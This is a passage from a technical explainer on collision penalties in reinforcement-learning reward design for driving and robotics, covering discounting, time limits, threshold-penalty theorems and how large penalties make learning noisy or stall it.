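The length of a step matters as much as γ. With γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps away gets only 37% of its full weight. At one step per second, that crash is 100 seconds away, which is a long wait on a ramp, but in a simulator with ten steps per second it is only ten seconds away. To keep the original discount rate per second in that simulator, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.999.

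Discounting also reduces the time charges that a crash would save. A car that expects no gap loses 6.3 points instead of 10 over a full 100-second wait. With K = 5, crashing gives that car a higher return only during the first 31 seconds, compared with the first 50 without discounting. A smaller discount factor can therefore weaken the incentive to crash on purpose, while also reducing the weight given to later accidents caused by the car's present actions.

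### When the time limit is part of the task

The merging example has a time limit of 100 seconds, but nothing in the traffic changes at that point. The limit may represent a real deadline, or the designer may have added it so that the simulator restarts regularly and the car experiences more situations. Pardo and colleagues argue that learning algorithms should treat these two cases differently.

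If the deadline is real, the best policy can become riskier as it approaches. For example, suppose a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine positions from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving up one position, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

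When a car is one position from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, while staying in the queue succeeds half the time. With two steps left, the safe action of staying in the queue becomes better. The car can still overtake if staying fails, so it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% if it overtakes straight away. There is no collision penalty here, so crashing is no worse than arriving late.

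The merging example has the same feature with K = 20. At second 80, if the car can either merge immediately or wait ten seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe, it should accept a crash risk of at most 3.3%. At second 95, if no safe gap will open before the limit, it should accept a risk of up to 35%. A car without a clock can't adjust in this way, because it receives the same information at both moments and the learning algorithm averages over them. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend adding the time remaining to the information the agent receives.

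When they did this for Hopper, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It gained some distance and fell only after the episode had ended, so the fall didn't reduce its return. A merging reward has the same weakness if the episode ends the moment the car changes lane. If the car cuts in so sharply that the driver behind can't stop, the impact comes too late to affect the return. The *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging* design would take some of these crashes into account, because it rewards the car only once it is 100 metres past the merging point.

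If the time limit exists only for training, the risks the car takes to beat it serve no purpose. Many algorithms use bootstrapping to estimate future reward. They update their estimate for one state by adding the reward just received to their discounted estimate for the next state. After a crash there is no next state, so they add no estimate to the reward. To avoid this needless risk-taking, Pardo and colleagues recommend that when time runs out in training, the algorithm still add the discounted estimate for the last state, as if the episode had continued.

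How the algorithm treats the time limit affects the incentive to crash. With γ = 0.99, a car that waits forever loses a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points from any moment onwards. If the algorithm bootstraps at the limit and K = 5, a car that never expects a gap does better by crashing than by waiting, whether at second 1 or second 99. If the algorithm treats the limit as a true ending, the incentive disappears after 31 seconds. Two teams could therefore use the same rewards and get different behaviour because their training code handles the limit differently.

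Bootstrapping at the time limit helped considerably in tasks meant to continue indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues used it to train Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. For four-legged walking robots, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that bootstrapping raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements on simulated walking tasks and notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

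### Training with a collision penalty of zero

If a crash loses a car enough future reward, the car could in principle learn to avoid collisions without an explicit penalty. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to test a reward function with no explicit collision penalty, and they describe the resulting policies as safe, but their reward contains a good deal of other information about danger.

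Vision-language models, which process both images and text, assess the traffic during training, but the finished car drives without them. One model compares a view of the road from above with a sentence describing a clear road and another describing a collision between two cars. When a detector spots a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal, a second model describes the hazard in words, and the match between this description and the camera image lowers the safety score.

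The safety score, between 0 and 1, sets the car's target speed. The reward at each step is the product of four factors, also between 0 and 1, for matching that speed, staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and not swaying. In the most dangerous scenes the target speed is zero, so a car that stops can earn the full reward. A collision normally replaces the reward for that step with a large negative number.

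For the experiment, Huang and colleagues set that number to zero and retrained their system alongside two others. Hitting a vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and did not end it. The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| System | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Recent episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit |
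|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| VLM-RL, an earlier system from the same group | 17.0% | 33.7% |
| ChatScene-PPO, which rewards smooth driving | 81.3% | 32.7% |

On ten test routes, DriveVLM-RL trained without the penalty reached its destination 50% of the time and averaged 0.20 collisions per attempt. With the penalty, it succeeded 57% of the time and averaged the same number of collisions. The difference in success could easily be chance, because each system had only three training runs and results varied widely between them. Without the penalty, DriveVLM-RL's collisions were gentle, at an average of 0.69 km/h, compared with 4.59 km/h for VLM-RL.

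The explicit penalty therefore seems to have added little to this reward function, at least on these routes. But a car that hits something in about one attempt out of five isn't safe by any ordinary standard. Even with a penalty of zero, hitting a vehicle meant losing future reward, because the car could receive up to one point per step for as long as it kept driving. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss could be as much as 100 points.

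Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist didn't bring that loss, because the episode continued. DriveVLM-RL still had the lowest rate of these collisions, which suggests that its descriptions of hazards helped, but it had at least one in more than a quarter of recent training episodes. The ending of the episode may not explain all of the difference between the two columns, because the simulation contained 20 other vehicles and 60 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the two groups move differently.

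ChatScene-PPO's high collision rate is evidence that ending the episode isn't enough to prevent collisions. Its reward includes a constant positive amount at each step, so a vehicle collision could also reduce its future reward, yet it collided in four out of five episodes. The reward may not be the only cause, because ChatScene-PPO uses a different learning algorithm from DriveVLM-RL.

Huang and colleagues also trained a car with the opposite kind of reward, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A parked car gets the highest possible return under this function. In testing, the trained car averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached its destination.

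## How large a penalty must be for the best policy to be safe

In the merging example, the best policy accepts a quick merge if its crash risk is below 1 / (9.5 + K). A larger penalty K lowers this limit, but no finite K brings it down to zero. If a gap has a one-in-a-billion crash risk, the best policy takes it unless K is around a billion or more. A finite penalty can rule out crashes completely only if the available risks can't be arbitrarily small.

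The simplest such case is a world without chance, where the car's actions fully determine what happens, including whether it crashes. As the previous section showed, every crash in the merging example scores lower than waiting out the full 100 seconds if K is above 10. So 10 is a threshold penalty, meaning that every optimal policy is safe if the penalty is higher.

This threshold applies when the car can always choose to wait, but a car that approaches the end of the ramp too fast may no longer be able to.

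### Crashes that have become unavoidable

A car that travels at 25 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 62.5 metres to stop. If an obstruction is 50 metres away and there is no room to steer around it, a collision is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable, because no sequence of actions can avoid a safety violation. They call an action unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. The designer has to specify which states are violations, such as touching another vehicle, but doesn't need to know which are irrecoverable.

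A longer delay between the mistake and the crash requires a larger penalty, because the agent may keep collecting reward during the delay and discounting shrinks a later penalty. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within H* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car on the ramp, H* is roughly the time it needs to stop, which is five one-second steps.

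In their formulation, the agent receives −C at every step forever after a violation, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ). They then look for a C large enough that the worst safe future has a higher return than the best unsafe one. Suppose all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

- After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever, for a total of [r_max × (1 − γ^H*) − C × γ^H*] / (1 − γ).
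- After a safe action, the agent can remain safe for ever and collects at least r_min at each step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ).

The safe total is larger whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With such a C, an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one is available. For γ = 0.99, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Range of rewards per step | H* | Threshold for C, charged at every step | The same as a single penalty |
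|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| −1 to 0 | 10 | 1.106 | 110.6 |

Ten times the delay raises the threshold about sixteenfold, because the doomed agent collects more reward and the penalty arrives later.

Subtracting one point from every reward raises the single penalty needed by 100, because a safe agent may now lose as much as 100 points over the rest of its existence and the penalty has to outweigh those losses. This is the effect of shifting rewards described in the previous section.

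The formula can overestimate the threshold considerably, because it uses only the range of the rewards. In the merging example, the car loses 0.1 points in an ordinary second and gains 9.9 in the second it completes the merge. With H* = 5 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a single penalty of 61.5. The real threshold is still 10, because a car that waits forever loses a discounted total of 10 points. The formula allows for an impossible case, in which a doomed car earns 9.9 points in each of its last five seconds.

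### Training robots with a calculated penalty

Thomas and colleagues built the formula into an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The algorithm trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move. It uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from situations the robot has already experienced, then learns from a mixture of real and simulated experience. This lets it detect a fall in simulation before the robot actually falls. Before each round of training, it recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

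Thomas and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a model whose predictions can be wrong. The model must output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in the set. If some action scores at least r_min / (1 − γ) on this pessimistic estimate, the action the agent chooses is safe. In practice, SMBPO averages over the networks' predictions instead, because judging by the worst one made the agent too cautious and hampered exploration. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the robots that Thomas and colleagues trained.

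Thomas and colleagues tested four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper from the previous section, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward wouldn't already encourage safety.

Over five runs per method, SMBPO earned returns similar to or better than those of four safety methods that don't predict the robot's movement, with a fraction of the violations. That comparison combines the effects of the penalty and of looking ahead. When C was set to zero, which removes only the penalty, the robots learned about as quickly but violated safety more often. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but a slower rise in reward.

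These experiments count violations during training, whereas the formula describes the best policy, which the agent may reach only at the end of training or not at all. The experiments show that a penalty of the calculated size is useful in practice, but not that unsafe behaviour stops at 0.106 or any other particular value.

### When actions have uncertain results

On a real ramp, the same action can end in a merge or a crash, depending on what another driver does. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to such cases in an appendix. They call an action p-irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least p, however well the agent behaves afterwards, and p-safe otherwise. They assume that after a p-irrecoverable action, a violation occurs within H steps with probability at least q.

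Their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, which is always negative because, as they note, q can't exceed p. The inequality they started from then has no solution with a penalty of zero or more, unless every reward is negative. Correcting the algebra wouldn't produce a single penalty that is always enough, because their definitions allow a safe action to be only slightly less likely to crash than an unsafe one. For example, when p is 1%, an action that crashes with probability 0.999% is safe and one that crashes with probability 1% is not. To make the agent prefer the safe action, the penalty has to be so large that a difference of 0.001 percentage points outweighs any extra reward from the unsafe one, and the difference can be made smaller still.

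A penalty formula for uncertain environments must therefore include the smallest difference in risk. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive such a formula for tasks without discounting in which the agent must eventually reach a good or bad ending. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending. Their penalty depends on two properties of the task.

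- The diameter, D, is the longest time the agent can expect to take to reach an ending, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one.
- The controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, one finds the state from which their probabilities of a good ending differ most. The controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

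Nangue Tasse and colleagues abbreviate controllability as C, but it is a difference between two probabilities and has nothing to do with the per-step penalty C above. With R_min and R_max as the smallest and largest rewards in the task, they replace the reward for a bad ending with

(R_min − R_max) × D / controllability

or with R_min if that is lower. They call this value the Minmax penalty and prove that any reward below it makes every optimal policy safe.

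The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the best policy were riskier than the safest one. From some state, its extra risk would be at least the controllability, so it would lose at least (R_max − R_min) × D in additional expected penalties. But an episode is expected to last at most D steps, and one policy's reward can exceed another's by at most R_max − R_min per step. The riskier policy could never make up the loss, so it couldn't have been the best.

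Read literally, the definition makes controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. This would happen with the quick and patient merges in light traffic, where neither ever crashes. The proof only needs pairs of policies that differ in risk, so the formula makes sense if one leaves out ties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues seem to intend this, since they give deterministic tasks a controllability of 1.

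A chain of four states illustrates the formula. The agent loses one point per step. One action leads straight to an unsafe state that ends the episode, and the other leads through a middle state to the goal. If the actions always work, the safe route returns −2, so the penalty for entering the unsafe state must be more than 2 points. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives exactly −2.

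Nangue Tasse and colleagues then let actions go wrong with probability p, which shrinks the difference in safety between the two policies to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.25 the difference is 0.5, which doubles the penalty needed for the same diameter. At p = 0.49 it is 0.02, which multiplies the penalty by fifty. When they based the penalty only on controllability, it didn't always produce the safest policy, and a penalty based only on the diameter did worse.

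### Is the Minmax penalty necessary?

The second part of the theorem in the 2023 version is false for some tasks. It states that any reward above the Minmax penalty makes the best policy unsafe. Suppose the merging car always finds a safe gap within 20 seconds. Merging then returns at least 8 points, while a crash returns at most 0 even when K is zero, so the best policy is safe without any penalty. Yet the formula gives a penalty of 1,000, because the car could wait for 100 seconds and the rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9.

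The Minmax penalty is best understood as sufficient for every task with the given range of rewards, but not necessary for all of them. Some tasks, such as the chain without randomness, require a penalty at least that large.

Even when a penalty is needed, the formula can give one far larger than necessary. In the dense traffic described earlier, where every merge has a 2% crash risk, the best policy switches from merging to waiting at K = 940.5. With a diameter of 100 and a controllability of 0.02, the formula gives 50,000, more than fifty times as much.

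At either value, the car never leaves the ramp, because waiting is the only policy with the lowest achievable crash risk. The theorem places no condition on whether the agent completes its task. A designer who would accept one crash in a million merges can't express that tolerance through a threshold that removes every avoidable risk.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Calculating the Minmax penalty exactly requires knowing how long every policy takes and how often it ends badly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead use the values that many learning algorithms already produce, which estimate the future return from each state. Their method tracks the highest and lowest values so far and sets the reward for an unsafe ending to the lowest value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward seen if that is smaller. This penalty starts at zero and adjusts as the agent learns.

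The method leaves out controllability, which amounts to setting it to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty corrects itself in a random environment, because each accident lowers the estimated values and so raises the penalty. This feedback can also push the penalty too high. The expected return from an irrecoverable state is roughly the penalty itself. If the highest value is positive, the rule then sets a new penalty larger than the old one, the value of the irrecoverable state falls to match, and the penalty rises again. The rule doesn't limit this growth unless returns are discounted, in which case the penalty eventually settles, possibly at a level much higher than the task needs.

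Their first experiment uses a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a quarter of its moves are random. A route of more than ten steps therefore returns less than zero, so if there is no penalty for lava, the agent can get a higher return by stepping into it immediately.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes with a fixed reward for the lava between −5 and 0, and results were averaged over 70 runs. With the smallest penalties, agents often ended the episode in the lava. With the largest, they took longer to learn. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. As the chance of a random move rose from 0 to 0.5, the method settled on larger penalties and the agent took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often, which is unavoidable because it starts next to the lava.

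The second experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified the task so that touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They trained a standard algorithm with and without the estimated penalty, along with two algorithms that limit accumulated harm, with the limit set to zero. Over ten runs, the estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. Robots trained with the other three methods learned to rush towards the goal and often hit hazards on the way. The robot trained with the penalty still reached its goals, but it earned less reward because it took long detours and the task also rewards movement towards the goal.

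This is good evidence that −1 was too small for the standard algorithm. It is weaker evidence for the estimate itself, because the comparison didn't include larger fixed penalties set by hand, such as −10 or −50, which might have done as well.

In a simpler task with one large pillar to avoid, adding random moves made little difference to the robot's failure rate or return. The method did worse on the original Safety Gym task, where the theorem doesn't apply because the robot can pass through a hazard and carry on. The robot still spent less time in hazards than it did with the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding them.

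### Keeping the best safe behaviour

A guarantee of safety doesn't ensure good performance, since a car that never leaves its parking space is safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for deterministic environments. With any penalty above a finite threshold, the best policy is safe and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can.

They divide the states into the viability kernel, from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, and the rest, from which failure is certain. As in the work of Thomas and colleagues, that failure must happen within some maximum number of steps, T. The agent receives the penalty once, when it fails.

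Inside the viability kernel, the agent can always choose a policy that never incurs the penalty, so its best return has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Outside the kernel, the agent will incur the penalty within T steps, so its best return falls without limit as the penalty grows. A large enough finite penalty therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying, from every state in it. An optimal agent that starts in the kernel then never incurs the penalty, so increasing it further doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

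In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [A × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (B − b) / γ − V] / γ^T

A is the largest reward in a doomed state. B is the largest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel. b is the smallest reward for an action that leads into the kernel. V is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel.

For the merging car with γ = 0.99 and T = 5, A, B and b are all −0.1 and V is −10. The formula gives 9.9, and the 0.1 deducted for time during the second of the crash brings the total to the threshold of 10. The rule of Thomas and colleagues gave 61.5 for the same car. The formula's value is lower because it takes into account that a car bound to crash can't complete the merge, which can't be inferred from the range of rewards.

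A large penalty preserves good driving only if a completely safe merge exists, which is why K = 1,000 worked in light traffic but not in dense traffic.

### What makes the threshold large

Massiani and colleagues use the example of a robot on a shelf to show how delay affects the threshold. The robot loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, which takes five seconds from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge instead, it gains one point per second while it falls and then breaks. The reward is deliberately bad, since it gives the robot points for falling.

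The paper describes discounting by a time horizon, τ. A reward delayed by τ counts for 37% of its size. With a horizon of one second, the paper's formula gives the following thresholds.

| Duration of the fall | Threshold penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.4 |
| 2 seconds | 13.7 |
| 5 seconds | 295 |

The growth is exponential because each additional second of falling shrinks the penalty by the same factor. A longer horizon lowers the threshold, but only up to a point. For a fall of one second, the threshold is 27 with a horizon of a quarter of a second, 4.4 with a horizon of one second, and 5.4 with a horizon of ten seconds. A robot with a longer horizon gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the points it will lose while driving along the shelf.

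Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer should penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain. On the ramp, this would mean penalising the car as soon as it can no longer stop, a few seconds before the impact. The penalty would then arrive without delay and could be smaller. But the designer has to know where that point lies, which depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the road.

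They also calculate thresholds for a simplified satellite, which fails if it falls too low or drifts out of radio range. Its engine is weak, so it may already be moving too fast to recover while it is still far from either limit. They use a discount factor of 0.6 and compare three reward functions.

| Reward function | Threshold penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the target orbit and staying there, 0 otherwise | any positive penalty is enough |
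| 1 for being near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, and a small cost for using the engine | 136 |

The second reward function rewards the satellite for passing through the target height at a speed from which it can't recover. The third penalises it in states that are still safe, which makes them less attractive than some unrecoverable ones. Both kinds of reward are common in driving, where a speed reward can go to a car that is already moving too fast to stop, and a time penalty can apply to a car that is waiting safely. Rewards that favour recoverable states, or penalise unrecoverable ones, never raise the threshold.

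No reward in the second function exceeds 1, yet the penalty has to be above 100, partly because of heavy discounting. With γ = 0.6, a penalty nine steps away counts for only 1% of its size, so a penalty of 111 counts as about 1.1.

All these thresholds depend on a maximum time to failure, and common mathematical models often don't have one. In a standard model of a walking robot, a robot that is certain to fall may take infinitely many steps to do so. In a model of landing honeybees, a bee that slows down smoothly enough never touches the ground. Massiani and colleagues argue that the models are unrealistic in these cases. Real bees land because their extended legs touch the ground first, and real robots that are going to fall do so quickly.

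### Agents that are rewarded for acting randomly

The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy exactly. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm on which SMBPO is based, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. A setting called the temperature controls the size of this bonus. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also means the best policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones.

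No finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, but *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large enough penalty can reduce the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, δ. The penalty the proof requires grows in proportion to the temperature but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making δ ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the penalty.

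Even a small δ may be too large for a car that spends a long time near danger. If the car has one unsafe action available at each step and takes it with probability 0.1%, it has a 9.5% chance of crashing within 100 steps.

The designer can avoid this by switching off the randomness after training, so that the agent always takes its most likely action. That policy is completely safe if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, which again depends on the temperature. On a grid with a cliff, a penalty that was large enough at a low temperature was too small at a higher one, because the agent could keep collecting its randomness bonus after going over the edge.

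The bonus can also make the agent safer, because when the penalty is large enough, few actions are usable close to a danger and the agent can collect more of the bonus by keeping its distance. Massiani and colleagues trained a pendulum to lean towards an angle it couldn't hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past horizontal. After training, they switched off the randomness and disturbed the motor with noise of up to half its maximum force. Pendulums trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed up in 16% of episodes, while those trained at 0.5 stayed up in every episode. The more robust pendulums stood closer to upright and so collected less reward.

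The same approach made a simulated hopper harder to knock over. With moderate noise, it stayed up in 31% of episodes after training at a temperature of 0.1 and in 92% after training at 0.8. But some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures stood still, like the car that stays on the ramp.

### Where thresholds don't apply

No driver can rule out a collision, because another vehicle may hit even a stationary car. If a collision is possible from every state, the viability kernel is empty and the theorem of Massiani and colleagues cannot guarantee safety from any state. They expect that penalising failure would then make the agent's behaviour worse, and suggest setting a limit on risk instead.

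A fixed penalty is poorly suited to meeting such a limit exactly. In an example from the same work, an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that earns a point and then causes failure. Under the limit on risk, the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. But with a fixed penalty, the best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At 10, all mixtures of the two actions score the same, so the agent may fail every time or not at all.

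The thresholds also use the same penalty for all harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty to the harm. Equal penalties matter most when the car can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose K = 100, γ = 0.99, and a car that can't stop in time must hit either a barrier in one second or a pedestrian in three. After discounting, the penalty is 99 points for the barrier and 97 for the pedestrian, so the best policy hits the pedestrian, and raising K widens the difference.

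The proofs cover optimal policies, but most agents learn approximate ones. Massiani and colleagues warn that their argument doesn't hold for neural networks, which don't store the value of each state separately. A large penalty on one side of the boundary can change the value estimates on the other side, so that safe states look dangerous or dangerous ones look safe. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

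In 2025, Massiani and colleagues tested hoppers trained with a penalty in the hundreds (the paper gives both 300 and 500). Even without randomness or disturbances, the hoppers stayed up in only 89% to 100% of episodes, depending on the temperature. Either the penalty was below the threshold for this robot or training hadn't found the best policy, and nobody has calculated the threshold for a hopper.

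## Why very large penalties can slow or stall learning

A penalty above the threshold makes the best policy safe, but the agent still has to find that policy. It can estimate returns only from the episodes it has tried, and a large penalty makes those estimates less reliable. Early in training, the agent crashes so often that it may stop attempting the task. Crashes may later become so rare that it hardly ever encounters the penalty.

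### Rare crashes and noisy returns

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that a collision penalty alone can't make driving very safe without making learning impractical. In their overtaking example, a drive without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes, and a drive with an accident returns −r.

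If accidents happen with probability p and carry a penalty of r, they lower the expected return by p × r. When this product is much smaller than 1, the agent may earn a higher return by overtaking recklessly. The designer therefore has to make r much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability down to p. For one accident in a billion drives, r must be well above a billion. Similarly, based on the indifference point in the merging example, K must be about 1/p to rule out a risk of p.

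A penalty of this size makes the return very noisy. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

variance of the return ≥ p × r² − (p × r + 1 − p)²

The proof takes three steps.

- The variance equals the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return.
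- Accidents alone contribute p × r² to the average of the squared return, and the other drives can't contribute less than zero.
- The average return lies between −pr − (1 − p) and −pr + (1 − p), so its square is at most (pr + 1 − p)².

When accidents are rare and r is at least 1/p, the bound is close to p × r². Making r ten times larger then makes the variance about a hundred times larger.

Suppose that in the merging example K = 1,000 and the quick merge has a crash risk p of 0.1%. A success returns 9 and a crash returns −1,000.5. With only two outcomes, the variance is p × (1 − p) times the squared difference between the two returns, or 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,009.5², which is about 1,018. The standard deviation is about 32, while a successful quick merge earns only one point more than a patient one.

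Averaging over many episodes reduces the noise slowly. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, so the car needs about 100,000 quick merges to bring the standard error down to 0.1. With K = 5, the variance is about 0.2 and the car needs 21 merges.

At a crash risk of 0.1%, misjudging which merge is better would hardly matter, because the quick merge has an expected return of 7.99 and the patient merge returns 8. At a risk of 0.2%, the quick merge's expected return is a full point worse. Yet 82% of batches of 100 quick merges would contain no crash, and in those batches the quick merge would look a full point better. A batch with one crash would average −1.1. An algorithm that updates the policy after each batch would therefore usually move the policy towards quick merges, and occasionally a crash would move it far in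 the other direction.

An accident with probability p per episode occurs once every 1/p episodes on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that maximises the expected return needs at least that many episodes. Faster simulators have made this more practical than it was in 2016. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, generated 2 billion steps of simulated driving in a day on one graphics processor. A merge in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' design takes about 250 steps, so at that speed a one-in-a-billion accident would occur about once every four months. With r = 1/p, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 34 years. More processors would shorten both times, but the simulator would also have to produce one-in-a-billion events at a realistic rate.

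The 1/p limit applies when the agent meets ordinary traffic and learns about danger only by crashing. A designer can change the first condition by starting more episodes in dangerous situations, and the second by penalising near misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead enforce safety with fixed rules outside the learned part of the system. Other sections cover near-miss penalties and fixed rules.

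### Why subtracting a baseline is not enough

Many algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly by making the actions taken in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. They commonly subtract a baseline from the return to reduce noise. The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action chosen. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the effects of a constant on them cancel out.

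A baseline works well when all returns share a large common part. If one action returns 109 and another 108, subtracting 108 leaves 1 and 0, so the difference between the actions is no longer small relative to the returns. But subtracting 8 from the two outcomes of the quick merge leaves 1 and −1,008.5, which are as far apart as before.

A good baseline also has to be estimated, usually by a neural network that predicts the return from the current state and is trained on data with the same rare, very large penalties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that subtracting a baseline only moves the noise from the return to the baseline estimate. They add that this noise grows with the number of decisions in an episode. To reduce it, they split driving into a hierarchy of choices, such as whether to change lane and which vehicles to give way to, so that each part learns from about a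 tenth as many decisions.

### Learning that moving is bad

At the start of training, the problem is the opposite, because the car crashes often. Trying is better than a full wait only if the crash risk is below 19 / (9.5 + K). With K = 1,000, the car must crash in fewer than 1.88% of its attempts, which an untrained car is very unlikely to manage.

While a beginner crashes in half its attempts to merge, it scores higher by waiting. But waiting teaches it nothing about merging, so it never becomes skilled enough for merging to be worthwhile. If it overestimates an action, it will try the action and discover the error, but it may never retry an action it underestimates.

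Suppose the car's first attempt to merge ends in a crash, and it estimates the value of merging as its average return so far. Lifting that average back above −10 takes one success with K = 20, five with K = 100, and 53 with K = 1,000. A car that always chooses the option with the higher average won't make those attempts. If it still tries a merge at random in 1% of episodes, 53 attempts take about 5,300 episodes, and each further crash adds about 52 to the number of successes needed.

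*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in a small grid world. The agent had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water, which carried a penalty and ended the episode. It saw the map as an image, and each episode used one of four layouts. The agent learned low return estimates for every state, including the safe ones. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode.

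Since only the goal gave a reward, reaching it safely scored higher than staying near the start. The agent had therefore failed to find the best policy, whereas for the car, staying on the ramp is the best policy. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent each square's distance from the nearest water, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal. The failure was therefore due not only to the size of the penalty but also to the agent generalising from dangerous squares to safe ones because it couldn't tell them apart.

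In practice, nobody can give the agent a perfect measure of danger. Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how many steps away the next failure was, and fed its estimate to the agent. Across four tasks, including simulated driving, agents given this estimate learned faster and failed less during training than agents using the same algorithms without it.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar collapse in language models in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A model receives 1 point for a correct answer, loses a fixed penalty of λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). Che and colleagues prove that training can instead push the model towards declining every question, including those it would get right.

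If the model answers with probability s, each update to its tendency to answer contains the factor s × (1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers therefore receives almost no learning signal. Developers often add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, but that penalty's effect on the tendency to answer shrinks by the same factor.

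The proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that different questions share some of the same parameters. Learning not to answer hard questions then also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model later began to recover, as the theory predicts.

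The proof doesn't cover driving, but the same factor appears whenever a policy acts with probability s and otherwise waits. A car that uses the same parameters in light and dense traffic could similarly learn to avoid easy merges in light traffic because of crashes in dense traffic.

Penalties don't always cause inaction. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalised language-model agents for breaking rules, such as acting before checking a required condition. With the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run. On a set of command-line tasks, agents trained with both the penalty and a reward for success committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained with only the reward, and took about three times as many productive actions. Success was rare in both groups, at about 10% and 12%.

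Li and Shi advise against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. Their advice doesn't rule out the time penalty in the merging example, since that penalty also applies while the car waits.

### Ignoring, stopping or removing a crashed car

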